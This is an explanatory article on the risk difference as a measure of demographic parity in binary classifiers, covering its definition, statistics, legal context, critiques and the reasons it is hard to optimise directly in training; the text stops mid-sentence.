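# The risk difference as a measure of demographic parity in binary classifiers, and why it is hard to optimise directly

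## What is the risk difference of a classifier?

The risk difference (RD) of a binary classifier is the rate at which it accepts members of one group minus the rate at which it accepts members of another. If a hiring model accepts 75% of the men who apply and 25% of the women, its risk difference is 0.5. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use the risk difference to measure how far a model departs from demographic parity, the condition that decisions do not depend on group membership. Many also try to keep it under a chosen limit during training, which is hard because it is calculated by counting yes/no decisions.

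### Scores, cut-offs and training loss

A binary classifier is a rule for making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to hire an applicant or grant a loan. It bases each decision on a list of features x, such as an applicant's exam results and years of experience. Most classifiers first use a formula with adjustable parameters to turn x into a real number, the score h(x), and then compare the score with a cut-off. The cut-off here is always 0, so a score above 0 means acceptance and any other score means rejection.

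The second stage applies the step function, which equals 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. It is also called the indicator or Heaviside function and written as 1[h(x) > 0]. Only the sign of the score matters, so scores of 0.01 and 50 both give 1. The average of the step function over a group of people is the share the classifier accepts, so every formula for an acceptance rate contains it.

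Training means adjusting the parameters until the classifier does well on past cases that already carry a right answer, the label Y. A loss puts a number on how badly it does. The most natural loss is the share of mistakes. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification*, code the labels as 1 and −1 and write this loss as

L(h) = E[ Pr(Y = 1 | x) · 1[h(x) < 0] + Pr(Y = −1 | x) · 1[h(x) > 0] ],

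where E stands for the average over the population. The first term counts wrong rejections and the second counts wrong acceptances. Minimising a count of this kind directly is intractable in general, so practitioners train on an easier function in its place, a surrogate such as the hinge, square, logistic or exponential loss. They return to the step function when the time comes to decide.

### Demographic parity and how the risk difference measures it

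Assessing fairness requires one more fact about each person, the sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. When it has two values, it splits the population into a group A and a group B. The loss above does not take this split into account, and a classifier with few mistakes can still treat the groups very differently. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) gives the example of employers who deny pregnant women certain jobs. Their records then contain a strong association between pregnancy and refusal, and a model trained on them can turn the malpractice into a general rule.

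Demographic parity requires the decision to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For two groups and a yes/no decision this comes down to a single equation, P(h(x) > 0 | A) = P(h(x) > 0 | B). The overall acceptance rate is a weighted average of the two group rates. Once those two agree, both equal the overall rate, and knowing a person's group no longer helps anyone to guess the decision. The risk difference is the amount by which the equation fails:

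RD = P(h(x) > 0 | A) − P(h(x) > 0 | B).

The risk difference lies between −1 and 1. At 1 the classifier accepts everyone in A and no one in B, and at −1 it does the opposite. A positive value means that A has the higher acceptance rate, a negative value means that B does, and 0 means demographic parity.

These are probabilities over a whole population, which nobody observes. On a sample of n_A people from group A and n_B from group B, the corresponding figure is

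RD = (number accepted in A) / n_A − (number accepted in B) / n_B.

Eight applicants, four in each group, will serve as the running example.

| Group | Scores h(x) | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1 of 4 | 1/4 |

The risk difference is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The applicant in B with a score of 3 adds as much to B's acceptance rate as an applicant with a score of 1 would.

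Exact parity is a strict requirement, so in practice people choose a tolerance τ and call the classifier fair if |RD| ≤ τ. This condition requires both RD ≤ τ and −RD ≤ τ. A constraint that included only the first would allow a classifier that heavily favours group B. In *Fairness-aware Classification*, an earlier version of the same group's paper, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) object that a previous method's constraint works in only one direction and so cannot prevent reverse bias.

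The same preprint illustrates the tolerance with a small admissions example. Of the male students, 51 have high grades and 49 low; of the female students, 48 have high grades and 52 low. A deterministic rule based only on grades can admit everyone, no one, only students with high grades, or only students with low grades. The first two rules have a risk difference of 0. Admitting only students with low grades gives 0.49 − 0.52 = −0.03. For admitting only those with high grades, the preprint gives 0.02, which looks like a slip, since 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03. With either value, all four rules pass at τ = 0.05.

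### The sample figure and the population figure

A sample can satisfy |RD| ≤ τ when the population does not, and the reverse. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, give the usual confidence interval for a difference between two proportions. With a and b for the two sample acceptance rates, the interval runs from RD − d to RD + d, where

d = z · √( a(1 − a)/n_A + b(1 − b)/n_B )

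and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the eight applicants d is 0.60, and the interval stretches from −0.10 to 1.10. Its upper end is a value that no risk difference can take. The formula rests on a normal approximation that needs large counts, and four people per group are far too few. One of the repairs that Romei and Ruggieri list adds roughly one imaginary case to each combination of group and outcome before the calculation; the interval then becomes −0.20 to 0.87. It still contains 0, so these eight decisions alone cannot rule out a classifier that treats the two groups alike.

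Larger samples reduce d, but slowly. With the same acceptance rates of 3/4 and 1/4, d falls to 0.05 only when each group has nearly 600 people. Cozzi, Perotti and colleagues (2025) describe the typical audit as comparing one point estimate with a preset threshold. They call this statistically brittle because it ignores sampling error and treats small groups like large ones. The problem gets worse when an analyst combines several attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, because each combined group contains fewer people.

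### Where the name and the measure come from

The term "risk" comes from medicine, but here it can refer to the chance of a desirable outcome, such as getting a job or a loan. Romei and Ruggieri trace the names of this family of measures mainly to biostatistics and to epidemiological studies that compare two groups. In those fields, the risk is the proportion of a group that suffers some outcome, and the risk difference, also known as absolute risk reduction, is one group's proportion minus the other's. Both proportions are calculated from a four-cell table of two groups by two outcomes.

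Computer scientists began using such tables in discrimination discovery, the search for unlawful discrimination in records of past decisions. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) defined measures of discrimination as functions of the four-cell table and used existing statistical tests for proportions. They applied the measures and tests to historical data and to classifiers trained on biased decisions, using a German bank credit dataset as a test case.

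Analysts in this field search many small groups of records because, as Ruggieri and colleagues explain, a bank may show no gap between men and women overall while older women find it extremely hard to get a car loan. The analysts compute a measure within each group and look first at the groups where it is largest. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) lists the risk difference among several measures for this ranking, along with ratios of the same proportions. Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the risk difference.

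Their definition looks different from the one above because it follows the medical convention of counting the bad outcome. It is the share of the protected group that a decision-maker refuses, minus the share of the unprotected group refused. If B is the protected group, the eight applicants again give 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The two definitions always give the same value, because each refusal rate is 1 minus an acceptance rate and the two 1s cancel. RD also equals the acceptance rate of A plus the refusal rate of B, minus 1.

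In an early paper on training fair classifiers, *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer called the difference in acceptance rates the discrimination score and modified a simple probabilistic classifier to reduce it. Later papers and software also call it the demographic parity difference, statistical parity difference or DDP, among other names. Some authors subtract the rates in the opposite order, so readers need to know which group comes first to interpret the sign. Others report only the absolute value.

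### Does British law set the tolerance at 0.05?

Neither demographic parity nor the formula for RD determines τ. Wu and colleagues call it a user-defined threshold and give the example that "the 1975 British legislation for sex discrimination sets τ = 0.05". The same sentence appears earlier in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017), which explains that this means a 5% difference. Neither paper cites a source for the claim.

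The statute's definition contains no such number. Section 1 of the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975*, as it stood in 1996, covers requirements that an employer or other body applies equally to both sexes. Such a requirement discriminates against a woman who suffers a detriment because she cannot meet it, if the share of women who can meet it is "considerably smaller" than the share of men and whoever applies it cannot justify it on grounds other than sex. That phrase was still in the Act in January 2010, shortly before the Equality Act 2010 replaced the Act. The wording doesn't specify whether to compare the two shares by subtracting or dividing. Pedreschi and colleagues nevertheless associate UK law with the risk difference, and US law and courts mainly with a ratio of acceptance rates.

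*What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a paper on hiring software, also finds that hard statistical targets do not seem to exist formally in British statute or case law. It contrasts this with the United States, where regulators have a numerical rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule.

A case from the 1990s shows that a gap below 0.05 does not necessarily protect an employer from a finding of discrimination. London Underground introduced a new roster for its train drivers, and a woman who could not work it brought a claim. All 2,023 men could comply, as could 20 of the 21 women (95.2%), a gap of 0.048. An industrial tribunal still found that the proportion of women who could comply was considerably smaller, and the appeal tribunal held in 1997 that it was entitled to do so, according to *Sex discrimination*, a case note from the employment-law publisher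 XpertHR. The tribunal could take into account how few of the drivers were women, and the common knowledge that more working women than men have childcare responsibilities. XpertHR also reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of indirect discrimination in 1998. The 0.05 threshold is therefore best read as these researchers' own statement and a convenient value for experiments, and whoever sets τ has to justify the choice on other grounds.

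### Where fairness can enter the process

A developer who wants a smaller risk difference can act at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data before any model sees them. Zhang and colleagues took this route in 2017: they estimated a network of causes and effects from the records, altered the probabilities of the decisions in it, and generated a new dataset from the result. Post-processing leaves the trained model alone and changes its decisions, for example by giving each group its own cut-off. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training itself, either as a hard constraint, a limit that the finished model must satisfy, or as a penalty, an extra term in the loss with a chosen weight. Wu and colleagues work with the hard constraint. Their starting problem is to choose the score h so as to

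minimise L(h) subject to RD(h) ≤ τ and −RD(h) ≤ τ.

The step function appears in the loss and in both constraints.

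## What does the risk difference say about fairness, and what does it miss?

A tolerance on the risk difference limits the gap between two acceptance rates, whatever the rates are. A gap of four percentage points counts the same at a college that admits half its applicants as at a firm that hires one in thirty. RD also doesn't depend on which members of each group the classifier accepts. Critics' objections to RD stem largely from these two properties.

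### Difference and ratio

An alternative to the risk difference is the ratio of the acceptance rates. The ratio here is the lower rate divided by the higher, so 1 means parity and smaller values mean a larger relative gap. Two hiring models show how far the two measures can disagree.

| | Higher rate | Lower rate | RD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

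With τ = 0.05, model 1 fails and model 2 passes. With a minimum ratio of 0.8, model 1 passes and model 2 fails. The ratio compares one applicant's chances with another's, and under model 2 an applicant from the favoured group is five times as likely to get a job as one from the other group. RD reflects how many people the gap affects. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, the gap is 100 jobs under model 1 and 40 under model 2.

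If a is the higher rate, then RD = a · (1 − ratio). A minimum ratio of 0.8 therefore allows a risk difference of up to 0.2a, which is 0.10 when a is 0.50 but only 0.01 when a is 0.05. The limits RD ≤ 0.05 and ratio ≥ 0.8 are equivalent when a is 0.25. The limit on the difference is stricter when a is higher than that, and the limit on the ratio is stricter when a is lower.

The ratio also has weaknesses. Its value depends on whether one counts acceptances or refusals. Model 2 refuses 95% of one group and 99% of the other, so its ratio is 0.96 for refusals, close to parity, but 0.20 for acceptances. The risk difference is 0.04 either way. The ratio is also unstable when acceptances are rare. If each group has 100 applicants, one more acceptance in the disadvantaged group raises model 2's acceptance ratio from 0.20 to 0.40 but lowers its risk difference only from 0.04 to 0.03.

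Switching to the ratio would not make training easier. Requiring B's rate to be at least 0.8 times A's is the same as requiring A's rate − 1.25 × B's rate ≤ 0. The left side is a weighted difference of acceptance rates, and both terms still contain the step function. Zhang and colleagues rearrange their own ratio constraint in the same way.

### The four-fifths rule and its legal standing

The best-known numerical test of selection rates uses their ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. Model 1's ratio is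 exactly 0.80, so neither provision covers it.

The rule allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The eight applicants in the running example have a ratio of 1/3, far below the limit, but an agency could disregard this because each group has only four people.

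Failing the test doesn't by itself make a procedure unlawful. The underlying doctrine is disparate impact, which can make an employer liable for a neutral-looking practice with unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act as including this doctrine, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

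The federal government has since turned against this doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order makes it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination.

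Agencies have begun to act on this view. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The EEOC is aiming for final action in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The rescission would not change Title VII or how other agencies apply the guidelines. Private claimants and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and some states and cities are adding rules such as bias audits for automated hiring tools.

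The doctrine matters for classifiers because employers increasingly use them to screen applicants. The EEOC had issued guidance on this subject, *Title VII and AI* (2023), before the change of policy. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows still defends that approach, calling traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account. For a developer, then, the four-fifths threshold is at most a warning level. American law has used a gap in selection rates as a reason to examine a procedure, and neither the statute nor the guidelines require a classifier to reach RD = 0.

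### How large can the risk difference get?

The largest gap a classifier can produce depends on how much the two groups differ in their features. Suppose that a classifier sees only the features x and not group membership. It then amounts to a set S of feature combinations that it accepts, and its risk difference is P(x in S | A) − P(x in S | B). The largest value over all possible sets, RD⁺, is the total variation distance between the two groups' feature distributions. When x can take a finite number of values, the formula is

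RD⁺ = ½ · Σ | P(x | A) − P(x | B) |,

where the sum runs over all values of x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no feature combination occurs in both groups.

To reach the maximum, a classifier must accept every x that is more common in A than in B and reject every x that is more common in B. Zhang and colleagues derive the same rule without mentioning total variation. They write p for group A's share of the whole population and η(x) for its share among people with features x. Accepting those people instead of rejecting them changes their contribution to RD by

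(η(x) − p) / (p(1 − p)),

averaged over the population. This is positive exactly when A is over-represented among them. A classifier that accepts in those cases and rejects in all others therefore has the largest possible risk difference. Reversing all its decisions changes the sign of RD, so the smallest possible value is −RD⁺.

Zhang and colleagues build their "constraint-free criterion" on this result. If RD⁺ ≤ τ, every classifier that uses only x satisfies |RD| ≤ τ, so a developer can train one without a fairness constraint. In their admissions example, 51% of the men and 48% of the women have high grades, so RD⁺ is ½ · (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, which meets the criterion at τ = 0.05. The symmetry also confirms that the preprint's 0.02 is a misprint for 0.03.

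Real data rarely come so close to balance. Zhang and colleagues calculated RD⁺ for two commonly used datasets, with men and women as the groups. Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Dutch has 60,420 records, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high-income occupation. They also made a variant of Adult in which they reduced every feature to two values and shuffled the sex column. On each dataset they trained four classifiers with no fairness constraint and measured RD on held-out data.

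| | Adult | Dutch | Adult, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD⁺ | 0.967 | 0.516 | 0.046 |
| Linear regression | 0.371 | 0.185 | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.434 | 0.156 | 0.001 |
| Decision tree | 0.316 | 0.184 | 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.447 | 0.144 | 0.001 |

All the classifiers stay within the limits, as the theorem requires. None comes near them, because predicting income does not require separating men from women as sharply as possible. Even so, all eight results on the two original datasets are well above 0.05. Only the artificial variant passes the criterion, which suggests that few developers will be able to do without a constraint. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, because a particular classifier can have a small RD on a population where RD⁺ is large.

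RD⁺ also measures how well the features predict group membership. If each acceptance is treated as a guess that the person belongs to A, and each refusal as a guess that they belong to B, the share of correct guesses, averaged over the two groups, is (1 + RD)/2. An RD⁺ of 0.967 therefore means that some rule can identify a person's sex from the other Adult features about 98% of the time. The figure is 76% for Dutch and 52% for the shuffled data, which is barely better than chance. This is why deleting the sex column does little to prevent a gap. Adding a feature can never lower RD⁺, and if x includes group membership itself, RD⁺ is 1.

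These are sample values, and RD⁺ can be higher in a sample than in the population. In a table with many detailed columns, most rows are unique, so a rule could separate the groups by memorising rows. An RD⁺ calculated directly from the counts would then be close to 1 even if the two populations were identical. The criterion is most useful when the classifier has only a few coarse features, such as the high and low grades in the admissions example.

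### The acceptance rate limits the gap

Even with features that separate the groups perfectly, the share of people a classifier accepts and the sizes of the groups limit its risk difference. Let r be the share of all applicants it accepts, and let p_A and p_B be the two groups' shares of the applicants. The gap in favour of A is widest when the classifier fills its places from A first and turns to B only if places remain. If r is at most p_A, this gives A an acceptance rate of r/p_A and B a rate of 0. If r is larger, everyone in A gets in, and the gap equals B's refusal rate, (1 − r)/p_B. The maximum is therefore

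RD_max = min( r/p_A , (1 − r)/p_B ).

If A makes up only 5% of the applicants, a classifier that accepts 5% of all applicants can accept everyone in A and no one in B, which gives RD = 1. With groups of equal size, the same acceptance rate limits RD to 0.10, so a tolerance of 0.05 permits half the maximum gap. A classifier that accepts 7.5% of A and 2.5% of B would pass, although applicants from A are three times as likely to be accepted as those from B.

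Indrė Žliobaitė examined this dependence in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) and argued that comparisons between classifiers must take their acceptance rates into account. One remedy is to divide RD by RD_max. With groups of equal size, model 1 from the first table accepts 45% of applicants, so its RD_max is 0.90 and its normalised gap is 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. Model 2 accepts 3%, so its RD_max is 0.06 and its normalised gap is 0.04/0.06 = 0.67. By this measure, as by the ratio, model 2 is more unequal.

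Without such a correction, a developer can reduce RD by accepting fewer people. Dividing both groups' acceptance rates by ten also divides RD by ten, but leaves their ratio unchanged. A classifier that rejects everyone has an RD of 0. When a paper reports that a new method lowers RD, readers need to know whether the acceptance rate also fell.

### What does parity cost in accuracy?

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive, for example the share who repay their loans. If the two groups have different base rates, a classifier that accepts both at the same rate must get some labels wrong. The error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

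Write q_A and q_B for the base rates, a and b for the acceptance rates, and e_A and e_B for the shares of wrong decisions in each group. The acceptance rate a differs from q_A only because of mistakes. Wrong acceptances raise it and wrong rejections lower it, while e_A counts both kinds together. The distance between a and q_A is therefore at most e_A, and the distance between b and q_B is at most e_B. Going from q_A to a, from a to b and from b to q_B gives

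|q_A − q_B| ≤ e_A + |RD| + e_B.

Suppose that 60% of A and 40% of B have positive labels. At RD = 0, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20. One way to reach this minimum is to accept half of each group. For every 100 people in each group, the classifier then rejects 10 with positive labels in A and accepts 10 with negative labels in B. If the groups are equal in size, the overall error rate is 10%. At τ = 0.05, the groups' error rates must still add up to at least 0.15, so the overall error rate is at least 7.5%.

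This is a minimum for any classifier, however good its features or training. It does not predict how much a constraint will increase error in practice, because an ordinary classifier already makes mistakes. Error rates of 0.15 in each group, for example, already satisfy the inequality at RD = 0. The bound also measures errors against the recorded labels, so its importance depends on how far one trusts those labels.

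### Can the rates match while the selection is unfair?

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made the best-known case against demographic parity as a definition of fairness in *Fairness through awareness* (2012). Equal selection rates do not show how carefully a decision-maker chose within each group. Suppose that A and B each have 100 applicants, 20 of them qualified, and an employer hires the 20 qualified applicants from A but 20 at random from B, of whom about 4 will be qualified. RD is 0, but about 16 qualified people in B are rejected, and the employer may later use the poor performance of those hired in their place as an excuse to hire fewer people from B. Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that a classifier should treat similar individuals similarly, which requires an agreed measure of how similar two people are for the task.

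If the features are informative for both groups, a defender of parity can reply that training also minimises a loss, so a learning algorithm would avoid most of the 32 mistakes that random hiring produces in group B in this example. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that near-random hiring in one group can arise without bad intent when a developer has little data about that group. The model then ranks members of A well and members of B almost at random, and a parity constraint hides the failure by equalising the selection rates. Checking each group's error rates alongside RD would reveal the problem.

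### Different base rates and biased labels

Hardt and colleagues also objected that parity can rule out a perfect classifier. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B will repay a loan, a bank that lends to exactly those people has a risk difference of 0.20. To reach parity, it must refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would default, and defaulting may leave people worse off than if they had never received the loan. Hardt and colleagues proposed equality of opportunity, which requires equal acceptance rates only among people with positive labels. A perfect classifier satisfies this criterion and also a stricter version, equalised odds, which requires equal acceptance rates among people with negative labels as well.

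Both alternatives rely on correct labels, and the case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels are wrong. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers in each group do their job well, but managers wrongly recorded 10 of the good workers in B as failures. The recorded base rates are 0.50 and 0.40. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly has a risk difference of 0.10 and satisfies equality of opportunity according to those records, yet it rejects 10 good workers in B. If the developer requires parity at an acceptance rate of 0.50, the classifier must accept 10 more people from B. These 10 acceptances are mistakes according to the records, but all of them are correct if the classifier's scores rank the wrongly recorded workers next.

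The example depends on the true base rates being equal, which cannot be verified from RD, because the same gap of 0.10 would appear if the managers' records were accurate. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out where the labels came from. The case for parity is stronger when the labels record past human decisions, such as whom a firm promoted, than when they record outcomes that no manager judged, such as whether a borrower repaid. Even a real difference in repayment can reflect earlier unfairness in pay or schooling, and people disagree about whether the lender should offset it or the remedy belongs elsewhere.

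Parity also has the practical advantage that an auditor can calculate RD without any labels. A bank can always count the applicants it accepted, but it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid, so it cannot directly measure equality of opportunity among everyone who applied.

A gap in rates can also reveal a selection criterion that has little to do with the task. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, which led the Supreme Court to examine them. It ruled against the employer because neither requirement had a significant relationship to job performance.

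### Parity by levelling down

RD does not distinguish between raising the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate and lowering the advantaged group's. In the running example, the classifier accepts three of four applicants from A and one of four from B. Accepting two more from B brings RD to 0, and so does rejecting two more from A. The second change makes two people in A worse off and no one better off. Philosophers call achieving equality in this way levelling down.

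The Office of Legal Counsel discusses a similar case. The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used an examination to decide which firefighters to consider for promotion, and white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, so successful candidates were not promoted. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had broken Title VII's ban on intentional discrimination, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable.

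Developers can prevent strict levelling down by fixing the number of acceptances. With four places for the eight applicants, parity means two from each group, so one person in A loses a place and one in B gains it. When places are not scarce, as with many loans, a developer can instead require that A's acceptance rate not fall. This can be expensive for a lender, because the classifier must accept more people from B who are predicted to default.

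Neither rule addresses the deeper objection that moving places from one group to the other is itself discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that even a race-neutral measure counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, an employer who limited RD between racial groups when training a hiring model could face the same charge as New Haven. Supporters of such limits reply that the unconstrained model's scores may already reflect past discrimination, so leaving the model alone is not neutral.

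### One cut-off hides the rest of the scores

RD compares the groups at a single cut-off, and another cut-off can give a very different result. The scores in the running example are 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group A, and 3, −1, −1 and −1 in group B. At a cut-off of 0, RD is 0.5 in favour of A. If the employer raises the cut-off to 2, only the applicant with a score of 3 gets in, and RD becomes −0.25, in favour of B. At a cut-off of −2, everyone in B and three of the four in A get in, and RD is again −0.25.

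RD can also be 0 when the two groups' scores differ. If one group has scores of 4, 4, −1, −1 and the other has 1, 1, −4, −4, a cut-off of 0 accepts half of each group, so RD is 0. A cut-off of 2 still accepts half of the first group but no one from the second, so RD is 0.5. A lender that also used these scores to set interest rates would treat the groups very differently, even at the cut-off of 0, where approval rates are equal.

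How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. If the cut-off is fixed and only the yes/no decision affects applicants, RD at that cut-off is the relevant gap. If the cut-off may move, a developer can calculate RD at every cut-off and report the largest absolute value, which is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two groups' score distributions. It is 0.5 for both sets of scores above. Keeping this distance below τ keeps the absolute risk difference below τ at every cut-off, but it means constraining acceptance rates at every cut-off instead of just one.

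## Why can a classifier not be trained on it directly?

A simple way for a training algorithm to change a classifier is to add the same number b to every score, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by b. The eight applicants have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3 in A and 3, −1, −1 and −1 in B, so the risk difference depends on b as follows.

| b | Acceptance rate of A | Acceptance rate of B | RD |
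|---|---|---|---|
| up to −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above −3, up to −1 | 0 | 1/4 | −0.25 |
| above −1, up to 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| above 1, up to 3 | 3/4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| above 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the obstacles to training on RD already appear in this table.

### Flat stretches and jumps

Neural networks and many other models learn by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. At b = 0, RD is 0.5. Moving b to 0.5 or −0.5 changes no decision, so the gradient of RD is 0 and does not show which way to move b. When b rises past 1, three applicants in B gain acceptance at once and RD drops from 0.5 to −0.25, so RD has no gradient at b = 1.

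With larger samples, RD changes in smaller jumps, but it is still constant between them. If each group has 10,000 people with different scores, one person crossing the cut-off changes RD by only 0.0001, and the gradient between crossings is exactly 0. The same is true of a network with millions of parameters, because RD changes only where somebody's score passes through 0. A penalty on RD would therefore contribute nothing to the training updates.

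The flatness comes from working with a sample. In a population whose scores have smooth densities f_A and f_B, the acceptance rates change gradually, and the slope of RD with respect to b is f_A(−b) − f_B(−b), the difference between the two groups' densities at the cut-off. A sample consists of separate scores and has no density at a point, so an algorithm has to estimate the slope from people whose scores are near the cut-off, which amounts to smoothing the step function.

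### Fair rules on both sides of an unfair one

An optimisation problem is convex if the loss is a convex function and the permitted parameters form a convex set. Every local minimum is then a global one, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the loss cannot get stuck at a poor solution. A limit on RD makes the permitted set non-convex. With τ = 0.3, the permitted values of b are those up to −1 and those above 1. Both b = −2 and b = 2 pass, since each gives an RD of −0.25, but their midpoint b = 0 gives 0.5 and fails. An algorithm that starts at b = −2 and takes small permitted steps can never reach b = 2, even if the classifier makes fewer mistakes there.

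With τ = 0.1, the only values that pass reject everyone or accept everyone. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, mapped the same effect with two parameters. They calculated the true risk difference of straight-line classifiers over a range of slopes and intercepts, using a small dataset with two features. In one region of the map, the lines leave all the data on one side. These classifiers have an RD of 0 but are useless because they give everyone the same prediction.

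The problem with the eight applicants arises whenever a linear rule with an intercept violates the limit on a finite sample. Adding a large enough number to the intercept makes the rule accept everyone, and subtracting the same number makes it reject everyone. Both new rules have an RD of 0, so the limit permits them, but their midpoint is the unfair rule. The set of permitted rules is therefore non-convex whenever the limit excludes even one linear rule. The smallest convex set containing all the permitted rules contains every linear rule, so enlarging the permitted set slightly cannot make it convex.

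Requiring exact parity makes training harder. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that a group of two people can have acceptance rates of 0, 1/2 or 1, and a group of three can have 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. They were discussing equalised odds, but the same applies to RD. With 1,000 people in A and 999 in B, a classifier has a sample RD of exactly 0 only if it accepts everyone or rejects everyone. Other classifiers can come within about a millionth of 0, so allowing a small tolerance avoids this problem.

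### Why one convex surrogate is not enough

The share of mistakes is also flat, discontinuous and non-convex, so developers train on a convex surrogate instead. This works because each term of the loss counts a mistake with a positive weight, and the aim is always to make it smaller. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) showed that a convex surrogate needs only to have a slope at 0 that makes the loss fall as the score moves towards the correct label. As the surrogate loss then approaches its lowest possible value, so does the share of mistakes. If the hinge loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the share of mistakes is also within 0.01 of its minimum. These minima are taken over all possible score functions, so the guarantee is weaker for a restricted family such as linear rules.

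A fairness limit is meant to keep RD near 0, the middle of its possible range from −RD⁺ to RD⁺. If a surrogate is close to its minimum, the developer learns little about whether RD is near 0.

Replacing the step functions in RD with a convex function κ also makes it easier to handle only one of the two constraints, RD ≤ τ and −RD ≤ τ. RD equals the acceptance rate of A plus the refusal rate of B, minus 1. With κ in place of each step function, it becomes RD_κ, which for a linear rule is a convex function of the parameters. The parameters that satisfy RD_κ ≤ τ therefore form a convex set. The other constraint contains −RD_κ, which is concave. It requires RD_κ to be at least −τ, and the parameters that meet this lower limit usually lie in separate regions.

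With κ(s) = max(0, 1 + s), the surrogate for the eight applicants works out as

RD_κ(b) = max(2, |b|).

This surrogate's values are not on the same scale as RD, but its shape shows the conflict. An upper limit of 2.5 allows all b from −2.5 to 2.5, while a lower limit of 2.5 allows b ≤ −2.5 and b ≥ 2.5, with a gap in between. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a convex-concave problem, for which they know only heuristic methods that find local optima. A linear surrogate avoids the conflict because a straight line is both convex and concave. Any curved surrogate needs a convex version for one constraint and a concave version for the other.

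### No applicant has a fairness loss of their own

An ordinary loss is a sum over cases, so an algorithm can calculate each applicant's contribution from that person's score and label alone. It cannot do this for the size of the risk difference, because the effect of one decision depends on the decisions about everyone else. For example, at b = 0, also accepting an applicant in B with a score of −1 reduces |RD| from 0.5 to 0.25. At b = −2, where the classifier accepts no one from A and one person from B, also accepting the same applicant raises |RD| from 0.25 to 0.5.

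The signed value is easier to handle because each acceptance in A adds 1/n_A to RD and each acceptance in B subtracts 1/n_B. An algorithm can therefore assign a weight to each acceptance once it is clear which group has the higher acceptance rate, but the weights change sign when the other group's rate becomes higher. The coupling also affects training on small batches, because the average gap within batches generally differs from the gap in the whole dataset.

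### How hard is the problem in theory?

With b as the only parameter, a computer can try all five possibilities in the table. With more parameters the number of possibilities grows quickly. According to a formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965, linear rules with d features and an intercept can divide n cases into accepted and rejected in up to

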